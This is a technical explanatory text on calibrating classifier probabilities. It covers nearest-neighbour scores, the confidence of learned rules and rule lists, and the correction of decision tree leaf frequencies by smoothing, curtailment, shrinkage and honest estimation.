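Distance weighting reduces bias by giving closer neighbours more influence. The score becomes the total weight of the positive neighbours divided by the total weight of all k neighbours. The weights may, for example, fall linearly with distance or exponentially with squared distance.

Weighting the neighbours unequally makes the score noisier. If all the neighbours have the same true probability p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p) × Σw² / (Σw)², where w is the weight of each neighbour. This variance is lowest when the weights are equal. A score from five neighbours with weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 is about as noisy as a score from four equally weighted ones. Weighting also produces many more distinct scores, but this does not make them better calibrated. In the population where every case has p = 0.2, weighted scores are even more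 spread out than unweighted ones.

Smoothing reduces the noise by pulling each score towards a prior value, as if the case had a few extra neighbours with a fixed mix of classes. For the patients, adding two ill and two healthy imaginary neighbours changes the six possible scores to 0.22, 0.33, 0.44, 0.56, 0.67 and 0.78. Each is within 0.03 of the observed frequency in the table. The right amount of smoothing depends on how much the true probabilities vary. If they are all 0.2, the best score is the base rate, whatever the neighbours' classes.

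People often choose k by classifying each training case from the others and counting the errors. Very different values of k may give almost the same count. Cucala, Marin and colleagues (2008), in *A Bayesian reassessment of nearest–neighbour classification*, found that ten values of k between 17 and 54 tied for the lowest error on a simulated data set with 250 training cases.

The k that gives the most accurate labels can also give poor probabilities. In Friedman's simulation with 20 features and 12,800 training cases, squared error was lowest with 17 neighbours, but labels were most accurate with 7,953. With that many neighbours, every score is close to the base rate of 0.5, which makes it a poor probability. The labels are still accurate because most scores stay on the correct side of 0.5, and averaging over more neighbours reduces noise, so fewer scores cross it by chance. When Friedman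 made three quarters of the cases positive, scores were pulled towards 0.75, which moved many negative cases above 0.5. The best k for accuracy then fell to 9, below the best k of 14 for squared error.

If the scores are to serve as probabilities, a proper scoring rule such as log-loss is a better criterion. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) includes 3, 5, 10 and 30 neighbours, with and without distance weights, among its candidate models. It repeatedly trains each model on part of the data and tests it on the rest (cross-validation), selects the model with the lowest log-loss, and then recalibrates the scores. Log-loss requires smoothing the scores so that none is exactly 0 or 1. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) suspect that such extreme scores caused the particularly poor log-loss of nearest neighbours, which were among the worst of their 21 classifiers.

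### Probabilistic nearest-neighbour models

A neighbour share does not come with a measure of uncertainty about the score or about k. Holmes and Adams addressed this in 2002 and 2003 by turning the method into a probability model. Cucala and colleagues give the basic formula. For two classes, if a share s of a case's neighbours is positive, its probability of being positive given all the other labels is

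P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(2s − 1))).

The parameter β, learned from the data, sets how strongly a case's label depends on those of its neighbours. If β is 0, every case has a probability of 0.5. If β is very large, the probability is close to 1 or 0, depending on which class has the majority. With β = 2, the shares 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 become 0.12, 0.23, 0.40, 0.60, 0.77 and 0.88, so the probability stays below 1 even when all the neighbours agree. The Bayesian version averages the probability over many values of β and k, weighted by how well they fit the data.

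Cucala and colleagues found this model flawed because being a neighbour is not always mutual. If three cases lie at positions 0, 3 and 4 on a line and k = 1, the nearest neighbour of the case at 0 is the one at 3, whose own nearest neighbour is the one at 4. Under the formula, the label at 0 depends on the label at 3, but not vice versa. This is impossible in a joint distribution, where dependence between two labels, given the rest, always goes both ways. So for almost all data sets, no joint distribution of the labels agrees with the formula.

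Holmes and Adams (2002) avoided this by defining the joint probability of all the labels as the product of the individual expressions. But these products do not sum to 1. For two cases with β = 1, the four possible pairs of labels give a total of 1.21. The total also changes with β and k, which distorts comparisons between different values of these parameters.

Cucala and colleagues instead define the joint distribution directly:

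P(all labels) = exp(β × Σ sᵢ) / Z,

where sᵢ is the share of case i's neighbours that have the same label as i, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The probability for one case now depends both on its own neighbours and on the cases that have it as a neighbour. Mutual neighbours count twice, which Friel and Pettitt (2010), in *Classification using distance nearest neighbours*, suggest might be seen as an ad hoc solution.

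The correction makes the calculations much harder because Z is a sum over every possible labelling of the training cases. With 250 cases and two classes, there are about 10⁷⁵ labellings. A common shortcut replaces the joint probability with a product of the individual ones. Cucala and colleagues found that this greatly overestimated β and k, and considerably changed the predicted probabilities in the middle of the range. They recommend a simulation method that took about 20 minutes on their example, compared with more than a week for an exact method.

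Accuracy barely changed. The versions of the model had error rates between 8.4 and 8.7 percent on 1,000 test cases, while ordinary k-nearest neighbours had error rates between 8.1 and 9.5 percent for the listed values of k between 15 and 54. The benefit is that the model gives a range of plausible probabilities for each case, so the classifier can mark a case as uncertain if the range includes 0.5.

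Friel and Pettitt also avoid the asymmetry, by treating every training case as a neighbour of every other, with an influence that declines with distance at a rate learned from the data. Their method was at least as accurate as the ordinary method on most of their benchmark data sets, but it took between 1 and 12 hours to run.

### Neighbours in a learned feature space

Euclidean distance between the raw pixels of two images is a poor measure of how similar their contents are. A neural network can convert each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same kind of object have embeddings that lie close together. The search for neighbours can then use the embeddings instead of the pixels.

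Karpusha, Yun and Fehervari (2020), in *Calibrated neighborhood aware confidence measure for deep metric learning*, tested neighbour scores on four image collections. The test images showed kinds of objects that were not in the network's training data. The score was the weighted share of neighbours that belonged to the predicted class. A neighbour at distance d had weight e^(−d²/T), with T chosen by log-loss.

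| Images | ECE, equal weights | ECE, linear weights | ECE, exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.092 | 0.205 | 0.024 |
| Cars | 0.100 | 0.122 | 0.015 |
| Online products | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.022 |
| Clothes | 0.325 | 0.178 | 0.003 |

For each collection, the accuracies of the three methods were within about 1.5 percentage points of each other, so the large differences in ECE came almost entirely from the scores. Linear weights gave closer neighbours more influence but made calibration worse for birds and cars. Exponential weights did best throughout, but only they had a parameter tuned by log-loss, so some of their advantage may come from the tuning rather than the shape of the weights.

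In *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, Wang, Yu and Ming (2026) simulated data with 100 features and measured the distance to the true probabilities instead of ECE. They trained a network on 2,000 cases and looked for neighbours among 2,000 others. Neighbours from the training data would have agreed with each other too often, because the network had pulled the two classes further apart in that data (3.7 units between the class centres) than in new data (3.0 units).

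For cases with a true probability between 0.35 and 0.65, the smoothed share of positives among 50 neighbours was off by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.107 for the network's own score. Over all test cases, the share's average error was larger than the network's, at 0.106 against 0.094. Sampling noise is greatest when the true probability is near 0.5, so the share's larger errors elsewhere must come mainly from bias.

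Wang and colleagues therefore use the neighbour share only to correct an existing score, which may already have been recalibrated. They take a weighted average of the share and the score. For each new case, they choose the weight and the number of neighbours that give the lowest log-loss on nearby labelled cases. If including the share doesn't lower the log-loss, its weight can fall to zero, which leaves the existing score unchanged.

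## What does the confidence of a rule mean once the rule has been selected?

A classification rule has the form "if a case meets these conditions, predict this class". Its coverage is the share of training cases that meet the conditions, and its confidence is the share of those covered cases that belong to the predicted class. If 50 of 1,000 past flights left in snow and 36 of the 50 were late, the rule "if it is snowing, predict a delay" has a coverage of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.72. Confidence is also called precision or rule accuracy (Obregon, 2026, *RCProb*).

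If someone writes down a rule before seeing the data, its confidence is an ordinary sample frequency. It is noisy when the rule covers few cases, but on average it matches how often the rule will be right on new cases. Learned rules differ because each one usually belongs to a larger list or set, which affects the cases it applies to, and because an algorithm chose it partly for its high confidence.

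### Reading a rule list from the top

To classify a case with a rule list, one goes down the list and stops at the first rule whose conditions the case meets. A default rule without conditions comes last and takes all remaining cases. Proença and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, give an example list that their program CLASSY learned from data on 101 animals.

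| Rule | Animals it applies to | Class frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| If it has no backbone | 18 | invertebrate 0.55, insect 0.45 |
| Else if it does not breathe air | 14 | fish 0.93, reptile 0.07 |
| Else if it has feathers | 20 | bird 1.00 |
| Else if it gives no milk | 8 | reptile 0.50, amphibian 0.50 |
| Otherwise | 41 | mammal 1.00 |

The milk rule's frequency of 0.50 for reptiles holds only for animals that give no milk and also have a backbone, breathe air and lack feathers. Read by itself, the rule seems to apply to all 60 animals that give no milk, but rules higher up the list cover 52 of them. Proença and van Leeuwen call the 60 animals the rule's support and the remaining eight its usage. Only five of the 60 are reptiles, so if the milk rule moved to the top of the list, its frequency for reptiles would drop to 0.08 although its wording stayed the same.

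The default rule's score is likewise a frequency among leftover cases, not the base rate. Mammals make up 41 percent of the animals but 100 percent of those that reach the end of the list. In some lists the default rule handles most cases. Chen and Rudin (2018), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, learned a list from the marketing records of 45,211 bank customers, 12 percent of whom had taken out a term deposit. Six rules have frequencies between 0.65 and 0.13, and the default rule gives the other 74 percent of customers a score of 0.07. In one of Obregon's examples, the other rules cover every training case, leaving none from which to calculate a default score, so the default rule uses the base rate.

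### When several rules apply

The rules in a rule set have no order, so a case can meet the conditions of several rules with different confidences. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) gives the example of a flight that leaves a large airport in snow at 18:30 on 20 December. One rule gives flights in winter snow a 0.72 chance of delay, and another gives evening departures from large airports a 0.35 chance. Neither number is the frequency of delays among evening departures from large airports in winter snow.

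The 1989 version of the rule learner CN2 builds an ordered list by finding a rule, removing the training cases it covers and searching again. The 1991 version learns unordered rules for each class against all the others, and takes a weighted average of the rules' class frequencies when several apply to a case. Other programs rank the rules, for example by accuracy, and use the highest-ranked one that applies. Yang and van Leeuwen object that this implicitly orders the rules again, because a lower-ranked rule then holds only where no higher-ranked rule applies.

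Their own method, TURS, uses the class frequencies among all training cases that meet the conditions of at least one of the rules. If the snow rule covers 100 flights, the evening rule covers 300 and no training flight meets both, the combined score is (72 + 105) / 400 = 0.44. They decided against using only the cases that meet both sets of conditions because, in their view, a rule's stated conditions would then no longer describe the cases its frequency is used for. The overlap also often contains too few cases for a reliable estimate.

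The combined frequency therefore describes a broader group than the one the new case belongs to. Suppose that two rules each cover 10 cases, five of them positive, and that the rules overlap on exactly those five positive cases. TURS would give a new case in the overlap a score of 5/15 = 0.33, even though all the cases there are positive and each rule has a confidence of 0.5. The TURS search tends to avoid such a rule set because it fits the training data badly, but the set is still possible.

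### How the search inflates confidence

Suppose a program considers 1,000 candidate rules that each cover 10 training cases. None of them has any predictive value, so each is right on any case with a probability of 50 percent, independently of the others. The chance that a particular rule is right on all 10 cases is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 rules is right on all 10 is

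1 − (1,023/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 0.62.

A program that keeps the rule with the highest confidence will therefore usually report a confidence of 1 for a rule that is no better than a coin toss. If no rule is perfect, the best one is almost certainly right on nine of its ten cases. Each candidate's confidence is unbiased on its own, but picking the maximum introduces bias. Obregon credits Jensen and Cohen with showing in 2000 that this effect distorts learning algorithms in general.

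Smoothing hardly helps, because adding one imaginary case of each class lowers the lucky rule's score only from 10/10 to 11/12, or 0.92, while its true rate is 0.5. The smoothed score depends only on the 10 covered cases, not on how many other rules the program tried. A perfect rule would appear by luck only 1 percent of the time with 10 candidates and would be practically certain to appear with a million, but its smoothed score would be 11/12 either way.

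Larger coverage helps much more. With 1,000 worthless candidates, the highest confidence averages 0.96 if each rule covers 10 cases, 0.66 if each covers 100 and 0.55 if each covers 1,000. Many programs therefore set a minimum coverage. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) required each of about 2,200 candidate conditions for predicting strokes to apply to at least 10 percent of patients, or about 1,000 people. Proença and van Leeuwen set a lower minimum and had more than 330,000 candidates for a data set of only 351 cases. Real candidates overlap heavily, so they offer fewer chances of a lucky result than the same number of independent rules.

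The most direct remedy is to fix the rules and their order, run down the list labelled cases not used in training, and count how often each rule is right on the cases that reach it. The lucky coin-toss rule would be right on about half of its cases. The new frequencies are unbiased estimates because the new outcomes had no influence on the choice of rules. The guarantee that Gupta and colleagues proved for fixed groups also applies to the rules of a finished list.

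However, cases set aside for a fresh estimate can't also be used for training. A rule that applies to 1 percent of cases will apply to only about five of 500 fresh ones, so its new estimate is unbiased but very noisy. And if someone uses the results to drop or reorder rules, the fresh cases become training data and the bias returns.

### Learners that output labels and learners that model probabilities

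CORELS, introduced in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), searches for the best rule list, judged by the labels it predicts, and proves that no better one exists. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) explains that CORELS minimises the training loss plus a penalty on the length of the list, and that the finished list returns a predicted class.

One can calculate frequencies for a CORELS list afterwards, but CORELS does not search for groups with different probabilities. Suppose 200 cases reach the same point in a list and 150 are positive. Another condition would split them into one group of 100 with 95 positives and another of 100 with 55. Both groups would still get the label "positive", so the number of errors would stay at 50 and the extra rule would only add to the penalty. CORELS therefore prefers the list without the split, which gives all 200 cases a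 frequency of 0.75. Both groups then have a grouping loss of 0.2² = 0.04.

CLASSY uses the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that allows the shortest description of the data. The total length in bits is

L(rules) + L(labels, given the rules).

Encoding a label that has probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the second term is a form of log-loss. CLASSY takes p from the smoothed class frequencies of the labels it has already encoded under the same rule. For the list of animals, the rules take 31 bits and the labels 110. In the example with 200 cases, the split would shorten the encoding of the labels by about 31 bits. A rule with one condition on one of 35 yes-or-no features takes less than 10 bits, so the list with the split has the shorter description.

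Counting the length of a rule's description also protects against lucky rules. If each label has a probability of 50 percent, the 10 labels that a lucky rule gets right take 10 bits to encode without the rule and log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits with it, a saving of 6.5 bits. But specifying one rule out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so adding the rule makes the total description longer. A rule that gets all 20 of its labels right would save enough bits to justify adding it, but the chance that any of 1,000 coin-toss rules does this is only 0.1 percent. CLASSY calculates the length of a rule's description from the number of conditions and features rather than the number of candidates, which has a similar effect. Counting description length makes lucky rules rarer, but it does not correct the frequencies of the rules that remain.

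Bayesian rule lists, the method of Letham and colleagues, use a prior distribution that favours short lists. Within a given list, if k of the N training cases that reach a rule and meet its conditions are positive, the rule's unknown probability has a Beta(k + 1, N − k + 1) distribution. This distribution has mean (k + 1) / (N + 2) and gives a 95 percent credible interval. In a list for passengers of the *Titanic*, the first rule gives adult men a 21 percent chance of survival (interval 19 to 23 percent), and the second gives the remaining third-class passengers a 44 percent chance (38 to 51 percent). The second figure covers only women and children because the first rule already covers adult men.

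The intervals treat the list as given, so they do not include the uncertainty caused by the search. For the coin-toss rule that was right 10 times out of 10, the distribution is Beta(11, 1) and the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.998, which excludes the true value of 0.5. Letham and colleagues also offer a version that averages predictions over many plausible lists. This accounts for uncertainty about the list, but the user no longer has a single list to read. On records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, the averaged version had an AUC of 0.775 for predicting strokes, compared with 0.756 for a single list.

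Wang and Rudin (2015), in *Falling Rule Lists*, add the requirement that the risk fall from each rule to the next, so that doctors can find the patients most at risk by reading only the first few rules. In their list for hospital readmissions, patients with bed sores and missed appointments come first, with a risk of 33 percent, and the default rule comes last, with 0.9 percent. They describe the risks in another of their lists as "directly calibrated to the data", but "the data" here are the data they used to fit the list.

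Requiring risks to fall down the list can conflict with the observed frequencies. Chen and Rudin consider 19 cases, 14 of them positive, and a rule that covers 11 cases, 8 of them positive. The remaining cases have a frequency of 6/8, slightly above 8/11, so the rule cannot come first in a falling list, even though the difference is probably due to chance. Their "softly falling" lists allow such a rule and give each later group the lowest frequency so far, so the remaining cases would get 8/11 instead of 6/8. This adjustment can only lower scores, and the list now predicts 13.8 positives instead of the observed 14.

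### Tests of rule confidence on new cases

The developers of these methods mostly tested labels and ranking.

| Method | Score attached to a rule | Tests on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS | none, only a label | accuracy |
| Bayesian rule lists | smoothed frequency with an interval | accuracy, AUC |
| Falling rule lists (Wang and Rudin) | falling risk | AUC |
| Falling rule lists (Chen and Rudin) | falling frequency | ROC curves |
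| CLASSY | smoothed frequency | accuracy, balanced accuracy, AUC |

None of these measures calibration.

Yang and van Leeuwen compared each rule's class frequencies in the training and test data on 31 data sets and averaged the absolute differences. TURS had smaller differences than CN2, CLASSY and the decision trees they tested. Only one method had smaller differences than TURS, but its rules were so broad that it classified poorly. Like ECE, the measure uses absolute differences, so even unbiased rules would not reach zero.

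Obregon's study is the most direct test of whether a rule's training confidence matches its accuracy on test cases. It used RuleCOSI+, an existing program that condenses a random forest or a set of boosted trees into a short rule list and gives each rule its training confidence as a score. On 23 data sets, more than 70 percent of the rules, not counting default rules, had a confidence of exactly 1. Among rules that applied to fewer than 10 test cases, confidence exceeded the share of correct predictions by an average of 0.19 for forests and 0.21 for boosted trees.

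In one example with 90 patients treated for warts, all six rules had a confidence of 1, but they were right for only 14 of the 17 test patients they applied to. One rule predicted success for patients aged 50 or under who had waited no more than about eight months for treatment. It was right for all 33 training patients it covered and for six of seven test patients.

One would expect selection to produce these gaps, although Obregon did not isolate it as the cause. The order of the rules may also contribute, because a rule's confidence is computed from all training cases that meet its conditions, while its test frequency is computed only from cases to which no earlier rule applied.

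RCProb, Obregon's alternative, changes both the search and the final scores. It pulls the confidence of rules with few cases towards the probabilities of the original trees, and none of its rules has a score of exactly 1. The average gap for rules with fewer than 10 test cases fell to 0.13, so much of the overconfidence remained. Mean log-loss fell from 1.90 to 0.44 for forests and from 1.69 to 0.49 for boosted trees, but the Brier score did not change significantly. Most of the improvement in log-loss therefore came from avoiding wrong predictions made with certainty. Obregon replaced probabilities of 0 with 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the log-loss finite, so each such mistake had a log-loss of 34.5, and a different replacement value would have changed the size of the improvement.

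Obregon also recalibrated the RuleCOSI+ scores on six of the data sets, using a separate calibration set. This reduced log-loss from 1.14 to 0.29 for forests and from 0.97 to 0.27 for boosted trees. But with two classes, a function that uses only the score gives every rule with a confidence of 1 the same new value. It can correct the average overconfidence of these rules, but identifying which of them reached 1 by chance requires a separate estimate for each rule.

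## Why are the leaf frequencies of a decision tree too extreme, and what corrects them?

Each path from the top of a decision tree to a leaf is a rule, so leaf frequencies share the main weakness of rule confidences: the learner uses the same labels to choose the groups and to calculate their frequencies. It starts with all the training cases at the root node. It tries every available question about a feature, such as "is income above 30,000?", and keeps the one whose answers separate the classes best. Each answer leads to a new node, where the learner repeats the search on the cases that reach it. A node that the learner does not split becomes a leaf. If k of the n training cases in a leaf are positive, every later case that reaches it gets the leaf frequency, k/n, as its score.

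### How splitting distorts the frequencies

To compare questions, the learner needs a measure of how mixed a node is, called its impurity. C4.5 uses the entropy,

f(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of positives in the node. It is 1 for an even mix and 0 for a pure node, which contains only one class. The best question is the one that gives the lowest average impurity in the new nodes, weighted by their numbers of cases. If a node has 10 positive and 10 negative cases, its impurity is 1. A question that sends 8 positives and 2 negatives one way, and the rest the other way, lowers the average to 0.72.

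The impurity function f is concave, so a split never raises the average impurity on the training data, even if the feature has nothing to do with the class. Without a stopping rule, the tree keeps growing until each leaf is either pure or contains only cases with identical features. If all the leaves are pure, every score is 0 or 1.

Zadrozny and Elkan name two faults in the resulting frequencies. The first is bias. The learner chooses splits that make nodes purer, which shifts the frequencies towards 0 and 1. Suppose every case in the node with 10 positives and 10 negatives has a true probability of 0.5, and 20 irrelevant yes-no features each divide the node at random into two groups of 10. The learner picks the feature that happens to separate the classes best. On average, the two new nodes then have frequencies of 0.74 and 0.26, although the true probability in both is still 0.5. Further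 splits widen this gap.

The second fault is variance. A leaf with 10 training cases and a true probability of 0.05 has a 60 percent chance of containing no positives, a 32 percent chance of one and a 9 percent chance of more. Its score is therefore usually 0 or 0.1, and it can never be 0.05. More cases in the leaf would reduce the variance.

Margineantu and Dietterich, in *Improved Class Probability Estimates from Decision Tree Models*, describe a third problem, a form of grouping loss. Suppose a leaf holds 100 patients with blood pressure above 160, 90 of whom have heart disease. The tree gives a risk of 0.9 both to a new patient with a pressure of 161 and to one with a pressure of 250, though the second is surely at greater risk. Correcting the leaf's frequency cannot fix this, because both patients would still get the same estimate.

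Zadrozny and Elkan found little benefit in changing the impurity function to 2√(p(1 − p)), which tends to give somewhat smaller trees.

### What pruning for accuracy removes

Most tree programs grow a large tree and then prune it by replacing branches with leaves. One common method, reduced-error pruning, removes a branch if it does not seem to improve accuracy on separate validation cases. This removes many splits that reflect only chance patterns in the training data, but it also removes splits that separate cases with really different probabilities if both sides get the same label.

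Provost and Domingos illustrate this with a single feature x that has a bell-shaped distribution in each class, with different means. The two curves overlap, and the most accurate tree has one split, at x = 1. If the classes are equally common and the means are 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, both with a standard deviation of 1, the tree gives every case above 1 a score of 0.84. The true probability rises from 0.55 at x = 1.1 to 0.98 at x = 3.

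A second split at x = 2 would give scores of 0.72 between 1 and 2 and 0.96 above 2, lowering the Brier score for cases above 1 from 0.134 to 0.119. However, both new leaves would still predict "positive", so accuracy would not change and reduced-error pruning would remove the split.

When the positive class is rare, pruning can remove almost every split. With a base rate of 5 percent, a split may find a group in which 20 percent of cases are positive, but the predicted label is still negative on both sides, so the split doesn't reduce the number of errors. The charity's tree shrank to a single leaf for this reason.

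Provost and Domingos conclude that the learning algorithm is at fault, not trees themselves. If the features are categories, a tree can have a separate leaf for every combination of them, so it can represent any conditional probabilities. If a feature is numeric, the leaves can divide its range into intervals narrow enough to follow the true probability curve as closely as one likes. They tested this on 100,000 training cases from the two overlapping distributions. C4.5 with pruning made a single split, and its scores were poor almost everywhere. Their modified version, C4.4, turns off all pruning and smooths the leaf frequencies, and its scores followed the true curve closely. The result was the same with a more irregular curve.

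The argument shows that a good tree exists, but not that a learner can find it. The experiment had 100,000 cases for one feature. With many features, a tree needs far more leaves to cover all the combinations, so each leaf gets few cases. Provost and Domingos accept that fitting a smooth curve would take less data in their example. They expect trees to be more competitive when there are several features and little is known about how the probability depends on them.

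Turning off pruning also keeps the splits that reflect only chance. An unpruned tree therefore depends heavily on some correction of its small leaves.

### Smoothing: the Laplace estimate and the m-estimate

The simplest correction is the Laplace estimate. With C classes, it replaces k/n with

(k + 1) / (n + C),

as if the leaf contained one extra case of each class. A leaf with five training cases, all positive, gets a score of 6/7 = 0.86 instead of 1. An empty leaf would get 1/C, so with two classes the estimate pulls every frequency towards one half.

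That is a poor target if one class is rare. Zadrozny and Elkan prefer the m-estimate, which pulls towards the base rate b:

(k + bm) / (n + m).

This is equivalent to adding m imaginary cases, of which a fraction b are positive. Nielsen (2004) points out in *MOB-ESP and other Improvements in Probability Estimation* that the Laplace estimate is the special case where b is 1/C and m is C. One can choose m by cross-validation or, as Zadrozny and Elkan suggest, set it so that bm is about 10, which makes m about 200 when the base rate is 5 percent.

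| Leaf (base rate 0.05) | Raw frequency | Laplace estimate | m-estimate, m = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 positives in 10 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.048 |
| 1 positive in 10 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.052 |
| 5 positives in 5 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.073 |
| 100 positives in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.092 |

For the leaf with one positive in 10, the raw frequency is already twice the base rate. The Laplace estimate moves it further away, to 2/12 = 0.167, while the m-estimate moves it closer, to 11/210 = 0.052. The Laplace estimate also scores the leaf with no positives above the base rate. With 1,000 cases in the leaf, the choice of method hardly matters.

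Both formulas have a Bayesian interpretation. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) derives (k + α) / (n + Cα) as the average probability of a class given the leaf's cases and a prior that treats all classes alike. The Laplace estimate uses α = 1, and a larger α pulls the estimate more strongly towards 1/C. The m-estimate corresponds to a prior centred on the base rate. With b = 0.05 and m = 200, this prior has a standard deviation of 0.015, which amounts to assuming that most leaves have true probabilities between about 0.02 and 0.08.

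That assumption explains the score of 0.073 for the leaf with five positives in five. In a group defined in advance, five positives in five would be a one-in-three-million event at a true rate of 5 percent, and 0.073 would be far too low. The same result is less surprising in a leaf that a learner found by trying many splits. Neither formula includes the number of splits tried, so m has to allow for it indirectly. On the charity data, the m-estimate narrowed the range of scores from 0–1 to 0.02–0.10, and Zadrozny and Elkan found that a wide range of values of m had similar effects. According to Obregon, the two estimates are still the customary correction for rule learners too.

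### Using the nodes above a leaf

The m-estimate ignores everything between the root and the leaf. Suppose that a leaf with one positive in 10 lies at the end of this path:

| Node | Cases | Positives | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 10,000 | 500 | 0.05 |
| After the first question | 1,000 | 80 | 0.08 |
| After the second question | 250 | 30 | 0.12 |
| Leaf | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The leaf provides little evidence, but the node above it has 250 cases and a positive rate more than twice the base rate. A score of 0.052 therefore seems too low.

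Zadrozny and Elkan's curtailment uses this information. It follows a new case down the tree until the next node has fewer than v training cases, then returns the current node's frequency. With v = 200, the score in the example is 0.12. Zadrozny and Elkan set v, like m, so that bv is about 10.

Unlike pruning, curtailment can remove one branch of a node and keep the other. The node then acts as a leaf for cases that would have followed the removed branch and as an ordinary split for the rest. Curtailment also does not depend on accuracy, so a split whose two sides predict the same label is kept if both sides contain enough cases.

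However, a fixed minimum can discard real differences. In the tree for the charity data, one node has 11,667 past donors, of whom 616 (5.3 percent) gave again. A split separates 30 of these donors, 15 of whom gave again. Curtailment gives these 30 the node's overall rate, 0.053, as their score. If that were their true rate, the chance that 15 or more would give again would be about five in a trillion, which is too small for the tree's search over possible splits to explain the difference. The m-estimate keeps part of the difference and gives them a score of 0.109.

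Even large nodes have somewhat biased frequencies, because the learner chose them for their purity. Zadrozny and Elkan therefore recommend applying the m-estimate to the node that curtailment selects. For the path above, this gives (30 + 10) / (250 + 200) = 0.089.

Older methods took a weighted average of all the frequencies along the path, but they had to learn many weights and could overfit. Agarwal, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, do something similar with a single parameter, λ. They start from the base rate and add the change in frequency at each step down the path, after shrinking it:

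score = p₀ + Σ (pₗ − pₗ₋₁) / (1 + λ/Nₗ₋₁).

Here p₀ is the frequency at the root, pₗ is the frequency after l questions and Nₗ₋₁ is the number of cases in the node just above. With λ = 100, the path in the example gives 0.05 + 0.030 + 0.036 − 0.014 = 0.102.

Agarwal and colleagues compared hierarchical shrinkage with shrinking the leaf frequency straight towards the base rate, which is the m-estimate with m = λ. They tested trees on eight classification data sets and chose λ by cross-validation. At 15 leaves, hierarchical shrinkage raised the AUC by an average of 6.2 percent for CART, another standard tree program, and 8 percent for C4.5. It also tended to do better than shrinking straight to the base rate. The gains were largest for small data sets and for trees with many leaves.

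These gains are in ranking. The formula has a weakness as a correction for small leaves, because the amount of shrinkage depends on the size of the node above and not on the size of the leaf. With λ = 100, the branch of 30 donors gets a score of 0.50, which is almost the raw frequency. That may be right for them, but a leaf with a single positive case under the same node would get a score of about 0.99.

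### Separate data for splitting and estimating

Smoothing and curtailment reduce the bias from the search but don't remove its cause. The direct remedy, as with rule lists, is to choose the tree's questions using one part of the training data and then compute the leaf frequencies from the other part. Athey and Imbens, who study how the effect of a treatment varies between people, call this honest estimation in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2015).

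In the earlier example with 20 irrelevant features, the new frequencies would average 0.5 in both nodes instead of 0.74 and 0.26. *Random Forests for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Estimation of Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2019) recommends honest trees because frequencies from the data used to choose the splits are "biased toward certainty".

The noise remains, and it may get worse because each leaf's frequency comes from fewer cases. An unbiased but noisy frequency is still miscalibrated, as with the nearest-neighbour scores, so an honest tree with small leaves needs smoothing too. When a leaf receives no fresh cases, *Uncertainty Quantification in Ensembles of Honest Regression Trees using Generalized Fiducial Inference* (2019) uses the frequency of a node higher up the tree, much as curtailment does.

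Athey and Imbens also change how the learner chooses questions. Their criterion accounts for the fact that the estimates will come from fresh data, and it subtracts a penalty for the variance that small leaves cause, which discourages splitting off a handful of cases. But *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) reviews evidence that the usual method of choosing splits one at a time often cuts off a few cases at the end of a feature's range, and that honest estimation does not solve the resulting small-leaf problems.

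*Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2026) proves that, with enough data, honest trees approach the true conditional probability if their leaves cover ever smaller regions and the number of cases grows fast enough to keep filling them. The choice of k in nearest-neighbour methods must meet the same two conditions.

In smaller samples, giving up part of the data can do more harm than good. Margineantu and Dietterich grew each tree on a random resample of the training data, which leaves out about 37 percent of the cases. They tried estimating the leaf frequencies from only the omitted cases, but this did not work well, perhaps because there were too few. Nielsen instead adds the omitted cases to the original counts, which makes the counts about 58 percent larger. This reduces the bias but does not remove it, since most of the labels in each leaf still come from the data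 that determined the splits.

Requiring a minimum number of fresh cases in each leaf avoids the noisiest estimates. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) does this for medical measurements. It fixes a single tree, then uses a separate calibration set in each leaf to estimate the chance that a patient's value exceeds a diagnostic threshold.

### Better rankings and better probabilities

Provost and Domingos ran the best-known test of the Laplace estimate, on 25 public data sets. They randomly split each set 20 times, using two thirds of the cases for training and one third for testing, and averaged the AUC.

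| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace against raw frequencies, both pruned | 21 | 2 | 2 | 0.017 |
| No pruning against pruning, both with Laplace | 13 | 3 | 9 | 0.002 |
| No pruning with Laplace against pruning with raw frequencies | 18 | 1 | 6 | 0.020 |

The Laplace estimate improved the ranking on almost every data set, most of all on sonar signals, where the AUC rose from 0.705 to 0.762. The benefit of not pruning is much less certain. Leaving trees unpruned raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.767 for hepatitis patients but lowered it from 0.982 to 0.946 for congressional voting records, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Provost and Domingos suggest that the noisier frequencies in finer leaves roughly cancelled out the leaves' benefit, and that larger data sets would favour unpruned trees.

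The study measured only ranking, and Provost and Domingos say that calibration did not matter for their purpose. The 21 wins therefore do not show that the smoothed scores were closer to observed frequencies.

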